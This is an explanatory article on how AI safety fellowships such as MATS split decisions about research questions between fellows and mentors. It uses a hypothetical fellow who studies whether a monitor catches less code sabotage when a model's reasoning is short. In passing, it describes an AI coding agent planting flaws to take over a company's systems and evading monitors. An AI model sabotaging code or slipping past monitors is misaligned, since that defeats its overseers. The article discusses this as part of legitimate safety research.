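# How AI safety fellowships give fellows ownership of their research problems

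## What does it mean for a fellow to own a research problem?

A fellow in an AI safety fellowship owns a research problem to the extent that the fellow has authority over the decisions about it and is accountable for the results. These fellowships are funded research programs, usually a few months long, that pair each fellow, a newcomer to the field, with an experienced researcher who acts as a mentor. They are one of the main ways into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The mentor usually arrives with a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions with reasons for pursuing them and an order in which to do so, and the fellow takes on part of it. Even within one program, how much fellows decide about their part ranges from very little to almost everything.

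### From application to final talk

MATS, a nonprofit originally named for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the largest of these programs. It counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort. In 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year. For that year's summer fellowship, from June through August, it planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

MATS opened applications for its summer program on December 16, closed them on January 18, and scheduled decisions for mid-March to early April. Applicants first choose tracks, which are broad areas such as Theory, Systems Security, or Policy & Governance. Those who advance can then apply to any number of streams in the tracks where they advanced. A stream is a group of fellows working under one or more mentors who share a research agenda. MATS likens this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Streams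 may require interviews, coding tests or writing samples. Successful applicants learn who their mentor will probably be when they receive their offer.

The main program then runs full time for 10 to 12 weeks. Fellow and mentor usually scope a project together in the early weeks, when, according to MATS, fellows are often still "refining or rethinking an initial project idea". After that they meet for at least an hour a week and message in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a program employee who helps with planning and obstacles but does not supervise the science. Fellows hand in a research plan around the midpoint. The program ends with a symposium, where fellows present their results to people from the wider field. They have traditionally given talks, but posters are planned for summer 2026. Fellows who want to continue can apply for a funded extension of 6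 to 12 months, with more autonomy.

MATS says that fellows and mentors develop research directions "collaboratively" and that fellows become more independent during the program. That may well be right, but a fellow and mentor can develop a direction together while one of them makes the final decision.

### Four decisions

Ownership of a research problem can be split into four decisions: which area to work in, which question to study within it, which method to use, and when to change course or stop. A fellow can make any of these decisions without making the others.

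The area is the part of AI safety the project belongs to. At MATS, most of this decision is made before a fellow arrives, because the program chooses its mentors first. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, described the process in a January 2026 podcast interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, on The Cognitive Revolution. MATS asks a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations to rate mentor applicants. Their ratings mostly determine who is selected, though MATS adds some mentors for diversity. Kidd put that winter's portfolio at about 27% evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and tend to do), 26% interpretability (the study of what goes on inside them) and 10% governance, and said the committee had tended to rate governance proposals low. Applicants still choose an area, but they choose from the limited options these mentors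 offer, with few in governance, and they do so months before starting research in the program.

The research question is what the project should find out. MATS mentors range from those who assign the question to those who will consider nearly anything the fellow proposes.

The method is how fellows try to get an answer, including which models to test, what data to collect, which proof technique to try, or whom to interview. This is the decision fellows most often make themselves, since a mentor with an hour a week can hardly make it for them. For example, in MATS's autumn listing, the mentors of one 2026 stream on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity say they will assign the project direction and give fellows "significant tactical freedom".

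The fourth decision is whether to pivot or stop. It is easy to forget because it isn't scheduled, and if nobody has discussed it, the mentor probably makes it by default. It also affects how much the fellow owns the other three decisions. A fellow who chose the question but may not drop it owned it only briefly. Pivoting in a short program also leaves little time for the new topic. A fellow who settles on a topic in week two of ten and concludes in week five that it is a dead end has half the program left, minus the time the final presentation takes.

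In August 2026, MATS announced the Residency, a separate program for experienced researchers. Applicants who want to start a new line of research must submit a 90-day plan, which MATS wants to cover "what evidence would cause you to revise, pause, or stop". Few newcomers could answer that well, but it is a good test of whether someone owns a problem, because a person who can't say what would make them quit is probably relying on somebody else to tell them when to.

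### Ruth's summer

Ruth, a hypothetical fellow, applies to four streams, hoping to work on interpretability, and gets an offer from a mentor who works on monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model, the monitor, can read that reasoning for signs of sabotage. Ruth's mentor has in mind a series of papers on when such monitors fail. In the first week, he assigns her the question of whether the monitor catches less sabotage when the first model keeps its reasoning short.

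From there she works largely alone. She picks three models, writes 200 coding tasks in which a model could sneak in a flaw, decides how to get the models to write shorter reasoning, and works out how to score the monitor. Her mentor reads her notes once a week and likes them. By week five she has a dull result. The monitor catches 93% of the sabotage when the reasoning is long and 91% when it is short.

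Ruth now thinks length was the wrong thing to vary. She suspects it matters more whether the model has information that something is reading its reasoning, and she wants to switch. Her mentor says no because a negative result is useful to him, he has a place for it in the series, and another fellow is already looking into the question she prefers. So she carefully finishes the study on length and presents it at the symposium as first author.

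She wrote all the code and made perhaps a hundred choices that shaped the outcome, and nobody would object if she called it her paper. But she controlled the method and nothing else. Her area was the one where she got an offer, her mentor supplied the question, and he decided that the work would go on. (He may have been right to. He knows the field and she has been in it for five weeks.)

Only the disagreement in week five could have shown anyone that Ruth lacked full authority. Had she found an exciting result, she and her mentor would have agreed all summer, and an outsider couldn't have told her apart from a fellow who had it. This makes ownership hard to measure. First authorship, long hours and a fellow's sense of having been in charge don't establish it. An observer has to know who would have prevailed in a disagreement, and in many projects none occurs.

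Mentors differ in how much ownership they want to give fellows. *Picking mentors for research programmes*, a LessWrong post by someone who took part in MATS in the summer of 2023, describes some mentors who mostly want engineers to implement their experiments, some who want something like research assistants to help develop the mentor's agenda, and others who want people on the way to leading research themselves. Ruth's mentor wanted a research assistant. MATS warned applicants in 2025 that mentors "vary considerably" in their influence on project choices. Applicants who care about ownership therefore need to find out what role a mentor has in mind before they accept an offer.

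### Owning a project is less than setting an agenda

If Ruth had won the argument, and had also picked the area and the question, she would own a project outright. But she would still not have set an agenda, which means choosing which questions to work on across several projects. To set one, she would need a view on why she should study monitoring rather than how to train models that don't sabotage anything. She would also need to know which two or three studies should follow this one, in what order, and which result would make her abandon the whole line of research.

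These are different skills, or at least the second requires much more. Researchers can usually tell within weeks that an experiment isn't working, but they can publish respectable papers on a badly chosen agenda for years before anyone notices that the papers aren't leading to anything useful. A 12-week program can therefore give a fellow some practice at the first kind of judgment but almost no feedback on the second.

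In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd makes a related distinction between "connectors" and "iterators", categories that MATS derived from talks with 31 senior people at AI safety organizations. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental work. Iterators also have strong research judgment, but use it to advance existing lines. By Kidd's account, most people in the field are iterators and most open jobs are for iterators, while connectors usually lead organizations they founded. Kidd says everyone wants to be an "ideas guy" but very few people want to hire one. If that is right, a fellowship could place its alumni very well by teaching them to own projects without teaching anyone to set an agenda, and the gap would not show up in its employment figures.

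MATS now somewhat separates work on a mentor's agenda from work on one's own. The fellowship places people in mentors' streams, while researchers in the Residency spend 6 to 24 months on their own agendas, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The entry requirements also differ. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* asks for "evidence of ability to steer a research program" for the staff-researcher track, whereas the fellowship is open to people with no AI safety experience. MATS also tells people who hope to join or extend an existing agenda that the Residency's track for founding new ones is not for them.

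### Why a program would want this

MATS selects fellows for depth, breadth and taste, and trains them in all three. Depth is thorough knowledge of one specialist field, with the technical skill to do new research in it. Breadth is wider familiarity with organizations, research agendas and useful tools. Taste is judgment about which questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to drop or change a line of research.

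A fellow can gain depth on an assigned question, as Ruth did, and can pick up a fair amount of breadth from seminars and from the people at the next desk. Taste is harder to develop that way. It overlaps heavily with deciding which question to pursue and when to stop, and people seem unlikely to get good at those decisions without making some and living with the results. MATS has asked fellows to rate their taste on a ten-point scale. A 1 means needing significant guidance on direction, and a 5 means noticing when one is stuck, but not necessarily finding a direction that will work better. A person at 8 can typically find and pursue fruitful directions alone, and a person at 10 could lead a research team. Ruth noticed in week five that she was stuck, which fits the description of a 5. Her mentor got his negative result, but nobody found out whether her new idea was any good, so she left without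 learning whether she was closer to a 5 or an 8.

Kidd made the case for ownership publicly in 2023, after a LessWrong reader asked how to choose between MATS and Astra. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, had announced Astra as a fellowship that would overlap with the next MATS cohort. Kidd listed five features of MATS, with "empowerment" first, and wrote that the program wanted fellows to become future research leads: "think accelerated PhD-style program rather than a traditional internship". In support, Kidd cited workshops on research strategy, a four-month extension, and significant opportunities for fellows to own their projects, "though the extent of this varies between mentors".

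This was a pitch to applicants who had another option, so it is better evidence of what MATS wanted to be than of what its fellows got. The parenthetical caveat about mentors is important because the mentor mostly has the final say on a project, while the program controls workshops and extensions. Kidd also lists four people who were mentoring in both programs that winter: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. A fellow working under one of them would presumably have had much the same say over the project in either program, whatever each program compared itself to.

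Mentors also have a reason to keep ownership of the research problem, because they join partly to advance their own projects, and a fellow who works outside their agenda contributes little to those projects.

Fellowships have several ways to shift decisions toward the fellow all the same:

- Programs and mentors set rules for project selection, from assigned topics to projects that fellows pitch.
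- Fellows write a research plan midway through, and have to justify the project in it as well as schedule it.
- Co-mentors offer a second senior opinion, sometimes with a share of the final say.
- Research managers help fellows plan and finish their work without directing the science.
- Extension phases give fellows more months and less supervision.
- Some programs let fellows pick their own topic.
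- Independent-research tracks take people who bring an agenda with them and need support more than direction.

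## Who chooses the project in a mentor-led fellowship?

Usually the mentor and the fellow both have some say, and the mentor decides how much. MATS lets its mentors set the rule and state it in the stream descriptions that applicants read. It decided to publish more about mentors' styles before its winter 2023–24 cohort, because some mentors were much more hands-off than others and it wanted to help applicants avoid a bad fit.

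Applicants make part of the choice before they arrive. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked applicants to rank the streams they wanted and mentors to rank the applicants, and planned to decide offers through a matching process that used both rankings. The research question is mostly still open at that point, though some streams ask for a research proposal with the application.

### Eight streams and five rules

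Mentors handle project choice in roughly five ways. The table sorts eight streams from MATS's autumn 2026 listing based on their mentors' own wording, starting with the approaches that leave the fellow the least freedom.

| Rule | Autumn 2026 streams | What the fellow decides | What the mentor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor assigns a project | Science of scheming; defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Method | Area and question |
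| The fellow picks from a list | Physical biodefense; pandemic modelling | Method, and the question within the list | What goes on the list |
| They settle it in discussion | AI forecasting; Alignment Research Center | Method, and a share of the question | Often unclear |
| Mentors pitch and fellows rank | Anthropic | Method, and a preference among questions and mentors | The pitches and the key milestones |
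| The fellow proposes and the mentor can refuse | AI for biosecurity | Method, question, and area within broad limits | A veto |

These eight streams are a small and lopsided sample. MATS described more than twenty others for the same cohort, and three of the eight concern biosecurity, although MATS's largest track is for machine-learning experiments. Some mentors also don't commit to one way of choosing projects. In MATS's *Policy and Governance*, a mentor who works on dangerous AI capabilities tells applicants that they may be assigned a project, pick one from a list, or discuss ideas.

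The table leaves out the decision to change course or stop, which few mentors mention. Among those who do, the fellow's freedom to make that decision doesn't follow the table's order. A fellow can be assigned a project and later have wide freedom to redirect it, or choose a project freely and then need permission to leave it.

### Assignments and lists

Fellows can still have some influence over an assigned project. The scheming stream studies how AI models might come to hide their real aims from their developers. Its mentors said they would "set the high-level project direction", but that they did not yet know exactly what the project would look like when fellows started in September. Fellows had no say over the area, but they probably had some influence on the research question. The cybersecurity mentors offered freedom only over tactics, as they had in MATS's summer 2026 cohort.

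Fellows may even end up directing a project that somebody else picked. In one 2026 MATS stream, on monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming, everyone works on a single project that the mentor chose before they applied. But the mentor also promises "a lot of freedom for day-to-day decisions and direction setting", and hopes that within a few weeks fellows will understand the project better than the mentor does and have a clear vision of where it should go. Ruth's mentor assigned her question too, but in week five she didn't have this freedom to direct the work.

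Fellows who pick from a list choose their question, but only from those the mentor already likes. The biodefense stream covers physical protection against engineered pathogens, such as protective equipment and shelters. Its mentors offered a short list of projects and met with fellows to discuss which ones excited or suited them most. The pandemic-modelling mentor did the same, and was also happy to hear fellows' own ideas.

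Two Google DeepMind mentors in the autumn cohort both used project lists, but their fellows could expect very different amounts of authority. One put fellows in teams of two or three, ran the program as a series of fast sprints with regular deadlines, and told applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea. In a team of three, a fellow also has to share every remaining choice with two peers. The other mentor proposed about five projects and expected fellows to "fully own" the one they took. This mentor saw the job as giving feedback and stress-testing decisions, and asked fellows to treat any suggested experiments as advice, "not orders!" Ruth could probably have switched questions in week five under the second mentor, even though she would have started from a list.

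Many mentors who assign or list projects add that fellows can pitch their own. At MATS, Redwood Research assigns projects by default but is "open to getting pitched". It works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is trying to get around them. Another control mentor in the summer cohort offered several projects and invited alternatives. Few fellows probably take up such offers, because a newcomer with ten weeks would have to turn down a project that an expert has thought through and wants to supervise, then convince that expert to support a different one. The hands-off DeepMind mentor would consider fellows' proposals only if they were well articulated, promising and close to the mentor's own interests, which is fair but hard for a beginner to achieve in the first week.

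### Settled in conversation

The descriptions of about half a dozen 2026 streams include a sentence saying that the mentor will talk through project ideas with the fellow. This could equally mean that the fellow arrives with a plan and gets advice on it or that the fellow agrees to one of the mentor's ideas.

One example is the forecasting stream, whose mentors come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. MATS's *AI Futures Project* lists possible projects for the winter 2027 cohort, including new scenarios, proposals for domestic AI regulation, economic models and the governance of outer space. Because the range is so wide, a fellow may have a lot of influence over the research area as well as the question. But the mentors don't say who decides if they and the fellow disagree.

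The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, pairs each fellow with a mentor. Together they decide which project makes most sense, given ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. This description doesn't specify whether the goals or the preferences count for more. Most ARC fellows work on several projects during their stay, so they have the advantage of choosing a question more than once, and by the second time they know something about how the first one turned out.

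Mentors' descriptions of their own habits can be more informative than their selection rules. Arthur Conmy, who led a summer 2026 stream on testing interpretability techniques, offered to talk through ideas. But he told applicants that he enjoys being "pretty involved in projects" and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly, which may matter to a fellow who wants to learn to steer. Abram Demski offered "some flexibility" about projects in his summer stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He planned to describe the current state of his research, ask fellows what interested them, and settle on a topic by week two.

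Other mentors divide the decision into stages. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, a mentor who studies how AI could enable dangerous biotechnology describes choosing a broad area with the fellow from a few directions the mentor proposes. The two then narrow it to a sharp question, which the mentor influences most, relying on their own sense of what is tractable and valuable. The fellow then "runs with the project" and has the most influence from that point, though both adjust it as it develops.

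In a London stream on mathematical theory, the mentor discusses a few problems with each fellow, who then spends time on each before deciding which to pursue. According to MATS, the mentor expects fellows to be working almost entirely on one problem by the third week. Trying the problems seems better than only discussing them, at least in theoretical work, where a problem can sound appealing in a meeting but leave the fellow with no idea how to start.

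### The pitch session

The Anthropic stream at MATS has the most elaborate procedure. Applicants apply to all of its mentors at once with a single application, and the mentors often supervise projects together. They cover most of experimental AI safety: control, interpretability, security, the possible welfare of AI models, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. The summer 2026 version was called "megastream".

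The program opens with a Project Pitch Session, where mentors present projects they would like to supervise. In the summer, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out and "derisk" them, which means running small tests to see whether an idea could work at all, before they submit their preferences. From week two, the stream assigns them to projects, taking into account their research interests and what they want from the fellowship. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor, and other supervisors who like it may join as co-mentors.

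Fellows can also pitch projects. What happens next is less clear, but since fellows can't mentor themselves, presumably a researcher has to like the idea enough to adopt it. If so, any of several dozen people could accept the pitch, which puts the fellow in a much better position than if a single mentor could reject it.

The fellow in this procedure has more influence over the area than a fellow in most assigned or list streams, because the pitches range so widely. The fellow also strongly influences the question. However, fellows only submit preferences, and the stream makes the assignments. Once the project starts, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker on its key milestones.

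The trial week is also short. In five working days, a fellow might seriously try two or three of the dozens of projects pitched, and has to rank the rest from their pitches. Apart from the ranking, the week is useful because it is the only time in the program when a fellow can drop a project without asking anybody.

Suppose Ruth had heard her mentor's question about short reasoning in a pitch session. She could have written 40 tasks instead of 200 and run them on one model over three days. If the true figures are the 93% and 91% she eventually found, the numbers of sabotaged tasks the monitor caught in the two conditions would typically have been within one or two of each other. That result couldn't have ruled out a modest effect, but it would have made a large one unlikely. Ruth could then have ranked the project low and spent Thursday and Friday on the question she came to prefer, if anyone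 had pitched it, and her mentor would have had to find someone else to produce his negative result.

Even if she had ranked the project first and joined it, the primary mentor would still have had the main say in week five over whether to continue.

### Proposals and vetoes

Some mentors ask the fellow to propose the project and keep only the right to refuse. The autumn stream on AI for biosecurity worked this way. Its themes included early detection of biological threats and faster design of medical countermeasures, and the mentor gave fellows "wide latitude" to choose a project within or near them, "subject to my agreement". This condition was meant to ensure that the project was useful and viable. Fellows who arrived undecided could explore several projects in the first week. The mentor offered strategic direction in two half-hour meetings a week but no help with debugging code, so fellows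 also had to make nearly all the decisions about method themselves.

Mentors can hold a veto throughout the program as well as at the start. Two mentors in the strategy track work on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could gradually lose economic and political influence as AI systems take over their roles. They describe three projects they would be excited about, and ask applicants either to sharpen one into a more specific question or to propose their own. They expect the best work from fellows who are "pursuing their own research taste". But they must approve a project before it begins, and they may make fellows change its scope if it drifts outside the target area. Fellows have more control over the question here than in any of the list streams, but the mentors keep part of the decision about changing course, which the hands-off DeepMind mentor mostly leaves to the fellow.

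How much a veto restricts a fellow depends on how often the mentor uses it and why. A mentor who refuses one proposal in ten because the data doesn't exist saves fellows months of wasted work. If the mentor refuses everything outside a narrow taste, fellows will learn to propose what gets approved, and their projects will look freely chosen to an outsider.

In the autumn cohort, fellows building organizations and products had the most freedom to choose their projects. In MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, Halcyon, which backs young companies, promises "full freedom" to fellows who develop products or organizations in AI safety, biosecurity or critical cybersecurity. It expects them to bring rough ideas and start building. Halcyon's fellows in general operations have the same mentors but mostly work on a project that Halcyon has already chosen, matching thousands of people in its database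 with companies that might hire them.

Another mentor in that track, interested in institutions for a world with very advanced AI, invites fellows to propose projects and helps them look for weaknesses in the proposals, aiming to settle on one within two weeks. A mentor for new founders also sets aside the first week or two for working out what to do. That is a large part of a ten-week program, but a founder who skips this step may spend the rest of it building something nobody needs.

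For winter 2026, MATS also let applicants apply with their own research proposal instead of under a mentor, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that this route would probably be more selective. In other programs, applicants normally propose their own topic.

### Anthropic's and Constellation's own fellowships

Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, separate from its stream at MATS. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows, in Anthropic's words, "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows over six months, with project selection and mentor matching in March 2025. The program has since grown to more than 200 participants in total, and fellows now work for four months.

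Anthropic decides the research area more firmly than MATS does. Fellows work on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities, so the program would not suit someone who wanted to study international agreements, for example. In a call for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its mentors "will lead projects in select AI safety research areas". Fellows may still choose and shape those projects, but the wording suggests that mentors have the final say once a project is under way. Anthropic says openly that the purpose is to make progress on questions it already considers important.

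Astra, the fellowship run by Constellation, pairs fellows with mentors before they choose a project, whereas in the MATS pitch session a fellow's project determines the mentor. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes how, after the pairing, the host organization pitches projects to fellows, who work out with their mentors which one to pursue. An Astra fellow chooses from a narrower set of projects but doesn't have to judge a project and a supervisor at the same time. The 2026–27 program runs for about six months, from September to February, so two weeks of indecision take up a smaller share of it than of a ten-week program.

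Constellation wants empirical fellows who take "ownership of ambiguous problems" and resolve them on their own. For Astra's strategy and governance stream, it looks for people who can work on "difficult and unscoped problems". In both cases it selects people who can already handle some freedom, though an unscoped problem leaves more of the question for the fellow to decide.

### What fellows reported in 2023

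Mentors write stream descriptions before they have met the fellow, so the descriptions can only state what mentors plan to offer. Some older evidence about what happened in practice comes from a MATS survey of fellows in its summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. About a quarter said they had "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the remaining half were somewhere in between.

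In its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows, MATS found that mentors most often "shaped" the fellow's project. Some took more control, assigning topics or offering lists of them. A group of mentors from New York University let fellows choose a project and mentor at the start, or propose their own project if it matched a mentor's interests. This is close to what the Anthropic stream does now, on a smaller scale.

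These figures can't be compared with those for the autumn 2026 streams, where half the sample assigned projects or offered lists, to show that fellows have lost freedom since 2023. The 2023 survey counted fellows, while the 2026 sample counts streams, which vary in size. The survey also relied on fellows' memories of their projects, whereas the stream descriptions record what mentors intended.

The estimate that a quarter of fellows had "total creative control" may be too high, because fellows whose mentors had never overruled them, like Ruth before week five, could reasonably report having it.

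Fellows did not always want total control, either. One winter fellow, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, told MATS that this had been great for intellectual freedom but that more involvement could have been useful. A summer fellow thought they would have worked on far less promising things without their mentor's research taste.

### Does choosing among pitches train judgment?

A pitch session helps match fellows with projects they like, which has some value because a fellow who loses interest by week three will probably do poor work. It is much less clear whether the session also improves fellows' judgment about research questions.

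The main reason for doubt is that a senior researcher has already done the hardest part, which is noticing the question, seeing why it matters, and rejecting several worse ones. Even a fellow who ranks the pitches at random will end up with a question that an expert considers worth several months of work. The researcher who pitches a project also becomes the fellow's primary mentor, so fellows have a good reason to rank people instead of projects. A fellow who ranks a dull project first to work with a famous researcher may be making an excellent career decision, but is not practicing research taste.

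Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, argues in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, a 2025 call for applicants, that research taste takes a long time to acquire because the feedback is poor, but very little time to use. A few weeks of choosing might therefore not help fellows much, while a supervisor can contribute a great deal in an hour and a half a week. Nanda says his main role is to "lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own", for example by helping fellows choose a good problem and know when to abandon a dead end.

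The argument for giving mentors a large say in a first project is good, but it explains less well how fellows develop their own taste in research problems. A fellow who hears only the mentor's verdict is relying on the mentor's judgment for that one project. To learn from that judgment, the fellow has to hear why the mentor prefers one question to another, and preferably guess before hearing the answer. Mentors can teach this way under any of the selection rules. A mentor who assigns a project and explains why they rejected four alternatives might teach fellows more about choosing than one who hands them a list and asks which project appeals to them.

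Nanda has applicants spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, though he publishes a long list of suggestions. He counts choosing interesting problems as part of the good taste he is looking for. MATS similarly had applicants to the empirical track for winter 2027 take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to particular streams. So if fellows choose well in a pitch session, that is partly because admissions selected for research taste.

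Fellows are most likely to learn something from the pitch session during its trial week. They have to guess which project will work, find a way to test the guess with little effort, and act on the result within days. The feedback is unusually fast, but it mostly concerns whether a project is feasible, rather than whether it matters.

The session could also provide slower feedback, because other fellows take on many of the projects each fellow turns down. Before the assignments, fellows could write down what they expect from their top five pitches, then compare their predictions with the results presented at the symposium. This would take perhaps an extra hour and show them how several choices turned out instead of one.

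Fellows who pitch a project have to find a question, explain why it deserves someone's time, and hear from experienced researchers why it might not. The other fellows don't get this practice. Even if nobody adopts the pitch, making it could teach a newcomer more about choosing problems than ranking twenty good ones would.

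## What does writing a research plan make a fellow decide?

Fellows can choose or accept a project without explaining why it is worth three months of work, but halfway through the main program, MATS asks them to explain this in writing. By then they have been working on the project for weeks, so they mostly decide how to use the remaining time and how to argue for a choice that they or their mentor made earlier.

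### What MATS asks for

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions and grading rubric for the summer 2024 cohort. The ten-week program began on June 17, and the plan was due on July 19, in week five. MATS wanted two to five pages and expected the plan to take five to eight hours.

Fellows start with a description of at most 120 characters and a short abstract. They then set out a threat model (how AI could cause the harm they hope to prevent) and a theory of change (the steps by which their research would reduce that harm). They also cover how the project might fail, why they chose it, what they will do and produce before the program ends, and what could come afterwards. Teams can submit a single plan, and fellows may deviate from their plans later.

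Graders give up to 100 points:

| Part | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | How much the work could affect the threat, whether it is feasible, and how neglected it is |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, open assumptions, ways the project could fail or do harm, and clear reasoning |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific tasks and products, enough time and resources, a timeline, and a fallback |

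A fellow can therefore earn more points for explaining why the work would help than for describing the work.

The last part follows SMART, a management checklist for setting goals. In MATS's version, goals should be specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and time-bounded. "Study how monitors fail" meets none of these criteria. "By the end of week six, run the monitor on all 200 tasks and report how much sabotage it catches" is specific enough that anyone could check at the start of week seven whether the fellow had done it. A goal can meet all five criteria and still be useless, so the plan also has to address relevance. Many people use the R for "relevant", but MATS covers that under the theory of change.

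MATS has said it assigns the research plan to give fellows practice in research strategy, to gather evidence for deciding who continues into the extension, and to leave fellows with a draft they can reuse in a grant application. In 2024, MATS modeled the plan on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, among other things.

Practicing strategy can conflict with drafting a grant application, because a good strategist tries to find out whether the project is worth doing, and the application has to persuade a funder that it is. Fellows who realize in week five that their project is weak have practiced strategy well, but their application is now much harder to write. The rubric reduces this conflict somewhat, because fellows earn points for admitting uncertainty and naming ways the project could fail.

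### Ruth's plan

Suppose Ruth's mentor refuses to let her switch questions two days before the deadline, so she has to write a plan for the study on short reasoning. The plan and its scores are made-up examples. MATS doesn't divide the points within each part, so a second grader could easily score the plan ten points higher or lower.

Ruth's threat model is that an AI agent that writes most of a company's code could plant flaws in it, then use them to take over the company's systems. Long reasoning costs money, so developers may train agents to keep it short, which could leave the company's monitor with too little to read. Ruth explains well how her study bears on this threat, and notes that the experiments are cheap. On neglectedness, she writes only that few people have studied reasoning length, without naming any of them. She gets 13 points out of 20. Graders look for how much the research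 could affect the threat, so another page on how terrible an AI takeover would be wouldn't have raised her score.

Ruth's theory of change has three steps. She measures whether monitors catch less sabotage when reasoning is short, developers learn from her results whether they can safely train for brevity, and they keep the reasoning long if they can't. The first step is solid. The other two depend on developers reading a fellow's paper and accepting higher costs as a result, and she can't name a team that wants the answer. She does better on risks. She points out that she instructed the models to commit sabotage, and that a model acting on its own might reason differently. She also plans to withhold the prompts that hid sabotage best.

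Graders also look for key assumptions. When Ruth tries to list hers, she realizes she never checked that her monitor was catching sabotage by reading the reasoning, since it also sees the finished code. If it can catch 90% from the code alone, the length of the reasoning could hardly have mattered in her tasks, and her 93% and 91% are no evidence that short reasoning is safe. So she adds a run in which the monitor doesn't see the reasoning. This takes a day or two and doesn't need her mentor's approval, because the method is hers to decide. She gets 30 points out of 40.

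Under planned activities, she schedules the new run for week six. She will read 50 of the cases the monitor missed in week seven, write a draft in week eight, and present at the symposium in week ten. If the monitor does almost as well without the reasoning, she will rewrite 60 tasks so that the flaws are hard to spot in the code, and publish a blog post instead of a paper. She gets 34 out of 40, losing points mainly because she left too little time for the rewriting.

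Ruth gets 77 points for a project she tried to leave on Wednesday. Writing the plan helped by making her improve her method and choose a fallback, but it gave her no new authority over the project. Her grader also can't tell that she wanted to do something else. MATS instructs fellows to justify choosing "this project in particular", but no question in the rubric covers which other projects they considered or why they rejected them.

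### How fellows scored

In summer 2023, seven alumni and one MATS employee graded the plans and gave an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on their planned research. In winter 2023–24, ten alumni did the grading and the median was 76. The medians for the three parts were 15 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40. (They add up to 79 because medians of parts needn't sum to the median of the whole.)

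MATS concluded from the winter scores that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan effectively. That seems fair, but the scores don't show that fellows learned this at MATS, because nobody graded a plan from them at the start.

Newcomers probably find it harder to explain how an experiment might help prevent a catastrophe than to describe the experiment, whoever chose it. That could explain the summer result more simply than the other possibility, which is that many fellows were working on projects whose rationale was understood mainly by their mentors. MATS could help distinguish between these explanations by comparing the scores of fellows who had "total creative control" with those of fellows who received their project from a mentor. By the winter, fellows were earning the same share of points for their theory of change as for their planned activities. Workshops on theories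 of change and on the plan itself may have helped that cohort, but it also consisted of different people.

MATS's more recent *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines whether the scores predict anything by comparing them with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows. SRP and FRP are initials for two names of the research plan. The comparison uses rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that a fellow's rank on the plan gives no information about their rank with mentors.

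| MATS cohort | Fellows compared with mentor evaluations | Correlation with mentor evaluations | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Eighth | 98 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Ninth (winter 2026) | 86 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

The correlation with mentor evaluations fell in each cohort, but each had fewer than 100 fellows, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. The ninth cohort's publication figure is also nearly meaningless, because those fellows had only six weeks to publish between their symposium on March 28 and the analysis, which MATS (2026) dates to May 10. The seventh cohort had much longer, but its plan scores predicted who published hardly any better.

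Mentor evaluations are also imperfect. MATS found that when mentors rate fellows on several qualities, the ratings mostly rise and fall together, as they would if each mentor had one overall impression of a fellow. Mentors may also notice mainly how well fellows run experiments, which is a different skill from explaining why the experiments matter. Even so, if the scores captured much of what makes someone a good researcher, they should agree with mentors more than they do, so MATS would have little reason to rank fellows by them.

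In its analysis, MATS recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function", a requirement that makes people do something they would otherwise put off. Weak correlations don't count against this use. If writing a plan improved every fellow's project equally, it would be well worth the time but wouldn't help predict which fellows would do best.

### From plan to grant

At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. The previous summer's figures were almost the same, at 70% and 80%. Of the 42 winter fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension, 30 received money. Many had reused parts of their research plan in the application.

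MATS attributed fellows' progress in grant writing to the plan and the accompanying workshops. It is impossible to isolate the plan's contribution. One of the fund's grantmakers ran a session on how it makes decisions, and other workshops covered theories of change and the plan. Staff also helped. In *About my job*, a MATS research manager lists preparing fellows for the plan and reviewing their grant applications among the role's tasks. Most of these fellows also wrote a real grant application, which would probably make people more confident even if they had never written a plan.

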